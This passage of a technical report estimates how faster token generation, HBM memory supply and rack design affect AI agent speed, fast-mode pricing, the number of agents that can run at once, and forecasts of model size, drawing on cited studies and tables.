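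The estimated saving depends on how much of the developers' time is counted. Over whole sessions, developers spent 92% of the time reading, typing or away, and generation took only 3.3%, so ten times faster generation would save 3%. Counting at most an hour of each pause raises generation's share to 14.5% and the saving to 13%.

Tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of the tool time. The median request's generation time was 28.8 seconds and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds, though the two medians needn't come from the same request. A request with those times would finish in about 3 seconds, a ninth of the original time. Most requests could therefore become much faster, even though the total time for all requests would fall by only 37%.

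Some of the long tool calls include model work, because an agent can hand part of a task to a second agent and wait for the result. Faster token generation would shorten these calls too, so the estimate of 1.6 may be somewhat low.

Benchmarks run without a person involved, and the model usually takes a larger share of the time. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports that tools took 35% of the time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 40% on 28 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 very long tasks, with 301 to 7,677 tool calls each, tools took 24%.

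*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Code ran five benchmarks with two open models, the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the time taken. The server had two H100 chips and, in one test, gave each request only about 30 tokens per second. A slower model accounts for a larger share of the time, so a forecaster who takes p from a slow server should calculate s from the same starting speed.

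Start-up time can matter as much as the time spent on tools. In 144 coding tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that 31% to 48% of the time went to starting the agent and its container (an isolated software environment), and 40% to 45% went to the model. Without start-up, the model's share would be about 80% for one of the two models tested and 65% for the other.

### Research and computer use

Agents that search the web spend some of their time waiting for pages to load. *SPORK* (2026) found that tool delays took 37% of the time on BrowseComp (a test of hard web searches), 19% on GAIA (a test of general assistance), and 16% on simulated business tasks, although it describes these delays as dominant. *JS²* (2026) reports that the model took 60% to 72% of the time on three sets of search questions, and 99.9% on short programming exercises whose code runs almost instantly. For an agent that analyzes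 satellite data, *Earth-Agent* (2025) reports that the model took 65% to 80% of the time, depending on which model was used.

Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard spend almost no time clicking and typing. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two such agents, S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. Planning each step and checking the result, both done by large models, took 87% of the time for S2 and 97% for GTA1. Screenshots and actions together took 3% for S2 and 1% for GTA1.

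The table applies Amdahl's law to these measurements, assuming that all of the model's time becomes 10 times shorter.

| Work | Model's share of time | Finishes sooner by | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, daily use | 41% | 1.6× | 1.7× | Zhu and colleagues |
| Coding tasks with start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× | *AgentCgroup* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | *TomasuLLM* |
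| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 2.4× | 2.9× | *TomasuLLM* |
| Very long coding tasks | 76% | 3.2× | 4.2× | *TomasuLLM* |
| Five benchmarks, open models | 71–98% | 2.8–8.5× | 3.4–50× | Yuan and colleagues |
| Hard web searches | 63% | 2.3× | 2.7× | *SPORK* |
| Search questions | 60–72% | 2.2–2.8× | 2.5–3.5× | *JS²* |
| Satellite data | 65–80% | 2.4–3.6× | 2.9–5× | *Earth-Agent* |
| Computer use | 87% and 97% | 4.6× and 7.9× | 7.7× and 35× | Abhyankar and colleagues |

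Most of these agents would finish 1.5 to 4 times sooner. The figures for *TomasuLLM* and *SPORK* are slightly too high because they count everything except tools as model time.

### Model time that isn't decode

Faster memory mainly speeds up decode, but model time also includes queueing and prefill. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a wait of 3.1 seconds before the first token of each step. The median step then produces 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. Ten times faster decode would shorten such a step from 6.1 to 3.4 seconds. If decode made up half the model time in their logs, the same change would speed up requests by a factor of only 1.2. The true factor is probably between 1.2 and 1.6, because long outputs account for much of the time and are mostly decode.

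The correction is larger for computer use. Abhyankar and colleagues found that most of the time S2 and GTA1 spent on planning and checking was prefill, because at each step these agents send the model a history of all the previous steps, including the screenshots. If decode was less than half of that time, making it 10 times faster would make S2 less than 1.7 times faster and GTA1 less than 1.8 times faster, far below the figures in the table. Taking fewer steps would help more, because it would save prefill, decode and tool time. The best agents in the study used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the tasks required.

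When the server can keep the context in its cache, prefill takes almost no time. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, decode was 91% to 98.6% of model time, but they limited the number of agents so that every cache fitted in memory. On busier servers, *JS²* found that queueing replaced decode as the largest delay. Faster decode can still help there, since requests that finish sooner make room for others.

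### A measured test of Amdahl's law

In *DiffResearch*, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and colleagues (2026) built a research agent and ran it on 100 tasks, first with Gemma 4 and then with DiffusionGemma, the version that generates many tokens per pass. The searches and instructions stayed the same.

| Stage | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 39.3 s | 3.7 s | 10.7× |
| Writing | 59.8 s | 5.1 s | 11.7× |
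| Searching | 3.9 s | 4.8 s | 0.8× |
| Whole task, average | 71.5 s | 11.9 s | 6.0× |

(The stages add up to more than the whole because the average for writing covers only the tasks that got that far.)

Searching was about 6% of the original time. If everything else became 11 times faster, Amdahl's law would predict a speedup of about 7, close to the measured 6. Searching then took about 40% of the shorter run, so an even faster model would have helped much less.

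The agent fetched only two results per query, and an agent that read dozens of pages would gain less. Both versions got nearly the same average quality score, 0.39 out of 1. But neither was reliable: when the researchers checked 50 claims from 10 of the reports by hand, the retrieved sources didn't support 26 of the claims.

### What fast modes offer

Anthropic and OpenAI sell faster service for the same models at a higher price. When Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. By June it cost twice the normal price for Claude Opus 4.8, and the same is true for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to a task that spends 60% of its time on generation.

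| Service | Date | Token speed | Price | Task finishes sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 1.6× |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, fast mode | May 2026 | 1.5× | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | June 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | up to 1.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | October 2026 | up to 8× | 6× | up to 2.1× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | November 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× | up to 1.6× |

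The Codex figures come from OpenAI's *Speed*, a user guide. An "up to" figure can be much higher than the speed customers are guaranteed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol but guarantees enterprise customers only a median above 80 tokens per second. Eighty is about 1.5 times the standard speed of 54 tokens per second implied by OpenAI's Ultrafast announcement.

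Anthropic says its fast mode doesn't affect quality, because the model is the same. But OpenAI describes Codex-Spark as a separate, less capable model, so its speed isn't a fair measure of the speedup a frontier model would get from faster hardware.

WorkOS, a software company, measured whole tasks by running the same job four times on each of OpenAI's services.

| Service | Median time | Estimated cost per run |
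|---|---|---|
| API, standard | 1,544 s | $10.73 |
| API, priority (now called fast mode) | 1,052 s | $20.36 |
| Codex, standard | 2,230 s | $13.26 |
| Codex, fast mode | 1,569 s | $29.84 |

Codex finished 1.42 times sooner in fast mode. If its tokens came 1.5 times as fast, as advertised, generation must have taken about 89% of the time. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they give a useful price for time:

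cost of an hour saved = extra cost per run ÷ hours saved per run

Each hour saved costs about $70 with the API and $90 with Codex, so fast mode is worth buying when an hour's delay would cost more than that.

Switching to the fast mode in the middle of a conversation costs extra, because that mode has a separate cache and the customer pays the full input price for the whole context. With Fable 5.2, the switch costs about $1.90 at 119,000 tokens of context, the median in the logs of Zhu and colleagues.

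The evidence on how customers use these services is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic recommends fast mode for debugging and quick rounds of changes while a person is present, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI reports that its engineers use Ultrafast to read logs and prepare fixes during outages. It names early customers in its announcement but doesn't say how much sooner they finish their work.

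### More reasoning in the same time

A user can also keep the old deadline and have the agent do more work. The gain is then different from the one in Amdahl's law:

tokens before the deadline = token speed × (deadline − time for everything else)

In the 10-minute example, the model spends 6 minutes generating text. It writes 18,000 tokens in that time at 50 tokens per second, and 180,000 at 500. At the faster speed, the agent can do 10 times as much reasoning in the same 10 minutes if the extra reasoning needs no extra tool calls. If it instead repeats the whole task, including the tool calls, it has time for only two attempts.

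More reasoning often gives better answers. In the Gemma 4 tests described earlier, using four times as many tokens raised the average score from 83.9 to 89.3. *MedProbeBench* (2026) compared systems that write medical guidelines. The best deep research agents scored 0.58 to 0.63, and the best models with simple web search scored about 0.53. The research agents took several times as long and generally wrote 12,000 to 17,000 tokens, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 for the search systems. Because the systems differed, the extra tokens may explain only part of the gain.

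Extra reasoning can even shorten a task. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Gemma 4 averaged 109 turns on a data-analysis benchmark with reasoning turned off and 18 with it on. Without reasoning, it kept repeating edits that failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. Failed runs often had longer contexts than successful ones, so high token use can be a sign that an agent is stuck, in which case generating tokens faster would only make it fail sooner.

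Comparisons of two settings can't show where accuracy levels off. For repeated attempts, a simple model gives an idea. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.3, at least one of two attempts succeeds 51% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. But real tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent solves half the tasks with a probability of 60% per attempt and can never solve the others, one attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average. Two attempts raise that only to 42%, and ten to just under 50%, so almost all the gain comes from the first few attempts.

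The agent also needs a way to recognize the correct attempt. Software tests can do this for code. GTA1 uses a second model to choose among several proposed actions, and that model takes 23% of the agent's time.

Limits on steps can hide the benefit of faster generation. The tests in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allow 250 steps and two hours per task. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, an average step takes 28 seconds, so 250 steps would take almost two hours. With 10 times faster generation, an agent could do about 400 steps in that time, but the limit would stop it at 250, after 75 minutes. The run would be shorter, with little or no gain in accuracy.

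### Does speed matter when nobody is waiting?

Stratechery argues that unattended agents need cheap memory more than speed. It bases this on a distinction between "answer inference", where a person waits for a reply, and "agentic inference", where computers carry out tasks for other computers. Stratechery regards fast coding as a temporary market, because developers still define the work and check the results. Once machines do this too, a job that runs overnight is just as useful if it finishes a few hours later. Faster CPUs for running tools would then matter more than faster GPUs.

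The makers of fast systems, who profit from selling speed, disagree. Harris, of Nvidia, argues that faster responses help most when the gain is repeated, as when a coding agent goes through many rounds of writing and testing. Er, of Cerebras, says that users no longer have to choose between a capable model and a fast one. OpenAI expects that experiments its researchers now run overnight will become short enough to run several times in a working day.

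OpenAI's example depends on how much of the overnight job is spent generating tokens. Fitting four rounds of a 12-hour job into a 10-hour day means finishing each round in 2.5 hours, or 4.8 times as fast. If the model generated tokens 14 times as fast, generation would have to take up at least 85% of the original 12 hours to reach that speed. If experiments took up half of the original time, each round would take 6.4 hours.

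The measurements partly support Stratechery's point about CPUs. In the developers' logs, doubling the speed of tools would make requests finish 1.4 times as fast, while doubling the speed of generation would make them finish only 1.26 times as fast. On most of the benchmarks, generation takes more time than tools, so doubling its speed would help more. Developers can also reduce the time spent waiting for tools. *TomasuLLM* describes a system that starts likely tool calls before the model asks for them, which made tasks finish 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast without speeding up generation.

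But without people in the loop, generation would take up more of the total time, rising in the same logs from 3.3% of a session to about 41%. This matters if a delay does harm, which it can even when nobody is watching, and if the work is hard to split up. A company with a thousand documents to review can run a thousand agents at once at standard speed. But an agent looking for the cause of a failure has to see the result of one test before it can choose the next, so running more agents helps much less than running a faster one.

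| Task | More useful | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of an outage | Fast tokens | Delay is expensive, and each check depends on the last |
| Customer support by voice | Fast tokens | The customer is waiting |
| Debugging with quick tests | Fast tokens | Many short steps follow one another |
| Reviewing documents overnight | Cheap capacity | Agents can work in parallel |
| Coding with hour-long tests | Faster tools | Generation is a small share of the time |

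Which jobs are worth speeding up also depends on the price of the fast mode. If it costs six times the standard price, the customer pays five times the standard price extra to save time. If it costs twice the standard price, the extra equals the standard price. Anthropic's change from six times to two therefore cut the cost of each hour saved to about a fifth for the same work. Some unattended jobs that weren't worth speeding up in February may be worth it now.

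## Estimating how many agents the world's memory can run

Giving one agent faster service uses memory that could have served several slower ones, and the supply of memory is limited. A forecaster can estimate how many agents could run at once with one division:

number of agents = memory available to agents ÷ memory one agent occupies

The formula works for capacity, in bytes, and for bandwidth, in bytes per second. The true limit is the smaller of the two results.

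Older estimates counted the copies of a model that one developer's chips could run. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate of about 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words per second. An estimate based on memory shipments covers the whole world.

### Memory shipped so far

The HBM shipped with AI chips has a total bandwidth of about 70 million TB per second, and the total is growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Epoch AI gets these figures by multiplying each quarter's shipments of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips by the bandwidth of each chip.

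The hardest part is estimating how many H100s and how many of the faster H200s Nvidia has sold, because its financial reports combine the two chips. Nvidia had sold about 4 million of them outside China by October 2025. Their total memory bandwidth would be 13 million TB per second if all were H100s and 19 million if all were H200s. Epoch AI estimates the mix from six public clues, such as reports of when H200 deliveries began.

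The 90% interval for the total is narrow, at 68 to 75 million TB per second, but it comes from varying the assumed versions of each chip and doesn't cover every possible error. The total includes chips not yet installed and old ones that may no longer run, and it leaves out smaller chipmakers such as Groq and Cerebras.

Total arithmetic capacity is growing more slowly, by a factor of 3.4 a year, even though arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth in individual chips. Part of the explanation is probably the H200, which does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has 43% more bandwidth. The choice of number format also matters, because chipmakers have recently added more 4-bit than 16-bit arithmetic.

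Estimates of how fast AI computing capacity is growing depend on the period and on whether they count all chips or only new ones. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer figure of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the capacity sold each quarter.

A better measure for agents combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Li uses such an index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times, so a forecast based on arithmetic alone would have been much too low.

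### What one agent occupies

An agent's context is usually much longer than a chat's, because it contains files, commands and test results. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions. The median input was 88,000 tokens, but 10% of inputs were longer than 272,000 and 1% were longer than 675,000.

Total memory use depends on the average context length, which the longest contexts pull above the median. A log-normal distribution fits these figures well, and its average would be about 130,000 tokens, 1.5 times the median. Epoch AI's longest setting, 128,000 tokens, is so close to this that it is a reasonable choice for an average coding agent.

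At that length, a cache takes up 4.5 GB for Kimi K2.6, 16 GB for the grouped-query design compared earlier, and only 0.11 GB for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A GB200 rack that holds Kimi's weights has room for about 2,900 of Kimi's caches. It could hold more than 100,000 caches the size of DeepSeek's, though the rack's computing speed would limit the number of agents long before that.

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, so increasing total memory increases the room for agents by a larger percentage. Eight B200 chips have about 1.5 TB of HBM, and eight B300s have 50% more. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up at least 0.8 TB on either system, which leaves about twice as much room for caches on the B300s. But the B300 costs more. In a second article under the same title, which includes a test with 384 simultaneous agents, SemiAnalysis found that the two chips performed about equally well for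 their total cost.

### Epoch AI's count for 2027

Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists three inputs: the supply of HBM, benchmarks of how many agents a chip can serve, and the cost of an hour of agent work.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts its estimate with projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027. Because HBM limits how many AI chips companies can make, the paper converts these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. It defines one agent as a session that runs around the clock on a model such as the ones Claude Code and Codex use.

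| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier models | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This accounts only for hours worked, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

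The choice of model changes the result most. If both rows assume the same number of chips, a frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as an agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026) explains in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI therefore treats the larger count as an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

The frontier range is wide partly because developers don't disclose how large their best models are. Prices are a clue, but they include profit. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, 12.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6 at $4. Epoch AI guessed in May that OpenAI kept about half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer sold close to cost. If OpenAI's margin is the same on GPT-6 Astra, its tokens cost about 6 times as much to produce as Kimi K2.6's, and the same chips could run twice as many agents as we would estimate from prices alone.

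The count also assumes that every chip runs agents, but developers use many chips for training and research, and data centers may not be ready when the chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the top frontier model companies, although those companies' share may grow a lot within a few years.

To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the hardware serves paying customers, a lower share than in their estimate of the number of agents. That would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents, bringing in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices. This is $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs, depending on how the ends of the two ranges are paired.

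The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. The estimate therefore implies that the industry is building for even faster growth. But current prices are a weak basis for a 2027 forecast, because the price of a given level of AI performance is, according to Stewart, falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If customers don't want that many agents even at lower prices, some of the chips will sit idle.

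### Token supply

Tokens per second are a better measure of work than the number of agents, because agents run at different speeds. In May, Epoch AI applied its formula for one rack to all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. The chips in these racks made up about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. The estimate assumes that all the racks run Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user, with answers of 1,000 tokens.

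| Input length | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the racks have to process 128,000 input tokens for each answer, and this prefill takes up most of the arithmetic. But an agent usually adds only a few thousand tokens to a context the server has already processed.

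If the servers kept the caches, each rack could serve about 790 such agents at 35 tokens per second, assuming Epoch AI's corrections and one token per pass. All the racks together would produce 1.3 billion tokens per second, 2.7 times the figure in the table. They would also have enough spare arithmetic capacity to process several thousand new input tokens per answer. Speculative decoding would raise output further.

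### Token demand

No one publishes worldwide demand for tokens from large models, so Epoch AI uses four substitutes. In the table, the output figures for Google and Exponential View assume eight input tokens per output token. The Meta and Apple rows show estimated demand if all software engineers who use AI daily, about 14 million people, used tokens at the same rate as the staff of each company.

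| Source of the estimate | Reported figure | Output tokens per second | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.2 billion tokens per second | 130 million | Includes many short search summaries, perhaps from small models |
| Exponential View, all providers | 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter | 560 million | Covers models of every size |
| Meta | 60 trillion tokens in a month for 85,000 employees | 160 million | One company, and not all its employees are engineers |
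| Apple | Up to $300 a day for some engineers | 0.8–4 billion | A spending limit, not actual use |

Apple's range depends on which model an engineer uses, since $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million with Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's highest demand estimate, 4 billion tokens per second, therefore assumes that 14 million engineers each spend the full $300 every day on Kimi K2.6.

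Both Google's traffic and the Exponential View total have grown about tenfold a year. This differs somewhat from the growth in demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, because some of the new tokens come from small models and lower prices have encouraged people to use more. More efficient models can also reduce demand for large ones by letting customers switch to smaller ones.

Agents make raw token counts even harder to interpret. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. The head of the research firm Futurum expects the ratio to reach 10 to 1. But most of the agents' tokens are text that the model has already processed and the server has cached. Rereading this text takes little new arithmetic, although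 the cache still takes up memory.

If demand grows 10 times a year and supply 3.4 times, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9 times a year. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, the racks could produce 6 billion tokens per second. Demand starting at 4 billion tokens per second would reach capacity in about five months, while demand starting at 200 million, Epoch AI's low estimate, would take just over three years. If supply instead grows 4.6 times a year, as in the newer index, it would take six months and more than four years, respectively. The evidence suggests that capacity for large models will run short if these trends continue, but the date is uncertain.

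### Why memory makers can't catch up quickly

HBM takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the 288 GB in one GB300 chip use roughly as much silicon as 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, so in the short run manufacturers mostly get more HBM by making less of something else.

AI servers need ordinary RAM as well as HBM. While an agent waits for a test to finish, its server can move the agent's cache from HBM to RAM and bring it back later. One system that SemiAnalysis tested had 3 TB of RAM in addition to its HBM. Downing says the RAM shortage was already getting worse in October 2026 and describes growing demand for caches as a further threat.

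The shortage is reflected in the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI finds that HBM rose from 52% of component costs in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in its May 2026 estimate. At that share, a 50% rise in HBM prices would make the components of an AI chip 32% more expensive.

If demand for AI keeps growing tenfold each year, new factories alone are unlikely to end the shortage, because supply has grown less than half as fast. Smaller caches would help sooner, since developers can release a new model faster than a manufacturer can build a factory. Demand could also fall short of expectations. Li and Bye consider a glut of agents possible, in which case the shortage could end before most of the new factories open.

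### Many slow agents or fewer fast ones

Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can run while giving each at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. The number depends heavily on the minimum speed, as the next table shows for a fixed stock of memory, 1,000 GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of context per agent. The estimates use Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency and 5 ms delay, and leave out prefill.

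| Tokens/s per agent, one token per pass | Tokens/s per agent, three tokens per pass | Agents generating at once | Total tokens/s, one token per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 2,870,000 | 35 million |
| 20 | 60 | 1,620,000 | 32 million |
| 60 | 180 | 337,000 | 20 million |
| 100 | 300 | 96,000 | 10 million |
| 180 | 540 | 6,000 | 1 million |

(The second column assumes that speculative decoding triples the speed without making a pass longer. That is optimistic for the first two rows, where checking drafts would use much of the racks' arithmetic.)

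With one token per pass, tripling each agent's speed from 20 to 60 tokens per second cuts the number of agents by almost 80%. Total output falls by only 38%, because each remaining agent produces three times as much. Tripling the speed again, to 180, cuts total output by about 95%, because the fixed delay then takes up 90% of the time for each token and leaves little time to read memory.

In the first row, the memory is full, so running agents even more slowly would not make room for others unless the server moved some caches elsewhere. At 60 tokens per second, the weights and caches fill only 15% of the HBM, so bandwidth is the limit. Doubling the bandwidth at that speed would allow 2.3 times as many agents, while doubling the capacity would not add any.

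Some of the unused capacity can hold the caches of agents waiting for tools. In the developers' logs described earlier, the model was working for 41% of the time between a request and its answer. At that rate, 337,000 agents generating text correspond to about 820,000 running sessions, and all their caches would fit in the HBM. A forecast that counts sessions could therefore be 2.4 times as high as one that counts only agents generating text.

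Better systems improve every row of such a table. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in the Artificial Analysis test, at 20 and 60 tokens per second. Each GB300 chip has only 1.7 times the bandwidth of an H200, so most of the gain must come from other improvements, such as faster links between chips, shorter number formats and better software. An estimate based only on memory shipments would leave out these improvements.

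The 20-token row is better for work that many agents can share, because it gives 60% more total output than the 60-token row and nearly five times as many agents. Faster agents may be worth the lost output when each step of the work depends on the last. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that about a million copies will be doing AI research by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A forecast of the number of agents needs to include their speed, since the same 1,000 racks could run nearly three million slow agents or only 6,000 fast ones.

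## Forecasting model size from memory capacity

Any count of agents assumes a model size, which memory also limits. An operator must fit the weights into a group of linked chips and read them fast enough for users. In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and training, used these two requirements to forecast that the largest models would have about 10 trillion total parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. For comparison, the open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

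### Memory read time

All the stacks in a rack can be read at once, so reading the rack's whole memory takes as long as reading one stack. The table uses Nesov's inputs.

| Processor | Capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Memory read time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 20 ms |
| H200 | 24 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 30 ms |
| GB200 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 24 ms |
| GB300 | 36 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 36 ms |
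| Rubin | 36 GB | 2.75 TB/s | 13 ms |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | 48 GB | 3.6–4.0 TB/s | 12–13 ms |

The Rubin row uses Nvidia's earlier bandwidth target. At the current 2.4 TB per second, the read time is 15 ms. The H100's stacks also run below 0.8 TB per second, which makes its read time about 24 ms. The H200 and GB300 take longer to read than the chips before them because their stacks are taller but no faster.

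In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope argues that serving a model is economical when each pass takes as long as the chips need to read all their memory once. The operator has paid for all the memory and wants to fill it with weights and caches. If a pass is shorter than this read time, the chips can't read everything they store, so some of the capacity is wasted. If a pass is twice as long, the chips could read everything twice, but reading the same weights and caches again is useless.

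Pope's argument assumes that the chips reach their rated bandwidth. With Epoch AI's figures of 30% of rated bandwidth and a 5 ms delay, reading all the memory in a GB200 rack takes about 85 ms. This is why agents got only 12 tokens per second in the earlier example with full memory. To generate tokens faster, an operator has to read only part of the memory at each step.

### Why the size of the rack matters

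Pope says that compute cost limits a model's active parameters, while the size of the scale-up system limits its total parameters. In a mixture of experts, any chip may have to send a token to any other chip. If an operator spreads one layer over two racks, about half of this traffic must leave the rack, over links that Pope says are about eight times slower. The size of a rack therefore limits the size of a layer.

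A model can still use several racks as a pipeline, with different layers in each. Pope compares the time that traffic takes inside a rack and between racks:

time inside ÷ time between = (1 ÷ 8) × 2 × experts per token × layers per rack

The factor of 2 covers the trip to the experts and back. With 8 experts per token and 10 layers per rack, the ratio is 20, so the slow links are not the bottleneck. But a pipeline adds capacity without increasing speed.

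Adding racks doesn't free space for caches. To keep N racks busy, the operator needs N batches in progress, and each rack stores all N batches' caches for its own layers. Doubling the number of racks halves the layers on each rack but doubles the number of users, so the caches on each rack take up as much space as before.

### Nesov's bound

Nesov asks how many racks a pipeline can have if each user is to get 80 tokens per second. Multi-token prediction is assumed to yield three tokens per pass, so one pass may take:

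3 ÷ 80 = 37.5 ms

Half the memory in each rack holds weights and the other half holds caches. If T is the memory read time, a rack needs T ÷ 2 to read its weights, and N racks in a row need N × T ÷ 2. At each rack, only one of the N batches is being processed, so the rack reads only 1/N of its caches. Over the whole pipeline, this adds up to T ÷ 2. The condition is therefore:

(N + 1) × T ÷ 2 ≤ 37.5 ms, or N ≤ 75 ms ÷ T − 1

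For GB200, 75 ÷ 24 − 1 is 2.1, so the pipeline can have two racks. A pass through them takes 36 ms, and a third rack would raise that to 48 ms. Half the memory of two racks is 13.8 TB, the capacity of one rack, which is enough for about 27 trillion weights at half a byte each.

For Rubin, 75 ÷ 13 − 1 is 4.8, which allows four racks. Each holds 20.7 TB, so the weights can take up 41.5 TB, or 83 trillion parameters. With Nvidia's lower bandwidth, the time is 15 ms and the formula gives exactly four, so the result is the same but with no margin.

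Before rounding to whole racks, the bound can also be written as:

weight bytes ≤ pass time × bandwidth of one rack − half the capacity of one rack

More bandwidth therefore raises the limit on model size, while more capacity at the same bandwidth lowers it. GB300 racks hold 50% more memory than GB200 racks, but only one fits into the time allowed, so the limit falls to about 20 trillion parameters. It falls because Nesov assumes the memory is always full. A real operator could use two GB300 racks and store fewer caches.

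The bound is also much too high if real systems are as inefficient as in Epoch AI's fit. A full pipeline of two GB200 racks would then take 125 ms per pass and give each user 24 tokens per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters would be faster because its weights take up only 5 TB. Reading them would take 34 ms, including the fixed delay, which allows 88 tokens per second before any caches are read. At 60 tokens per second, which Nesov considers realistic, the system could also read 2.8 TB of caches. The forecast for 2026 is therefore possible on today's hardware, but with little of the spare room that the bound suggests.

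### From training compute to a forecast

A bound says how large a model can be, not how large developers will want to make it. For that, Nesov estimates how much arithmetic they can spend on pretraining, the main stage of training on text:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

As training compute grows, parameters and training tokens should grow together to get the best result from it. Nesov takes 40 tokens per parameter from Meta's Llama 3 report as the ratio for dense models. For mixtures of experts, he calls the ratio of total to active parameters sparsity. Other research suggests that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is three times the dense ratio at a sparsity of 8 and six times at a sparsity of 30, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

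The 2028 model shows how the calculation works. Nesov assumes that a leading developer trains it for three months on 3 gigawatts of Blackwell chips at 40% of their rated speed, or 2 × 10²⁸ operations. At 240 tokens per parameter:

active parameters = √(2 × 10²⁸ ÷ (6 × 240)) = 3.7 trillion

This model would need about 900 trillion training tokens, 4.5 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes exist. Nesov splits this factor evenly between repeating the data 2.1 times and making the model 2.1 times as large. The model then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and, at a sparsity of 30, about 240 trillion in total.

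| Year | Largest practical system | Memory bound, total parameters | Training operations | Active parameters | Total parameters wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 H100 servers | 1.3 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | 1 H200 or 2 H100 servers | 1.1–1.3 trillion | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | 2 GB200 racks | 27 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
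| 2026 | 1 GB300 or 2 GB200 racks | 20–27 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 4 Rubin racks | 83 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 4 Kyber racks | 442 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 3 groups of 8 Kyber racks | 1,700 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
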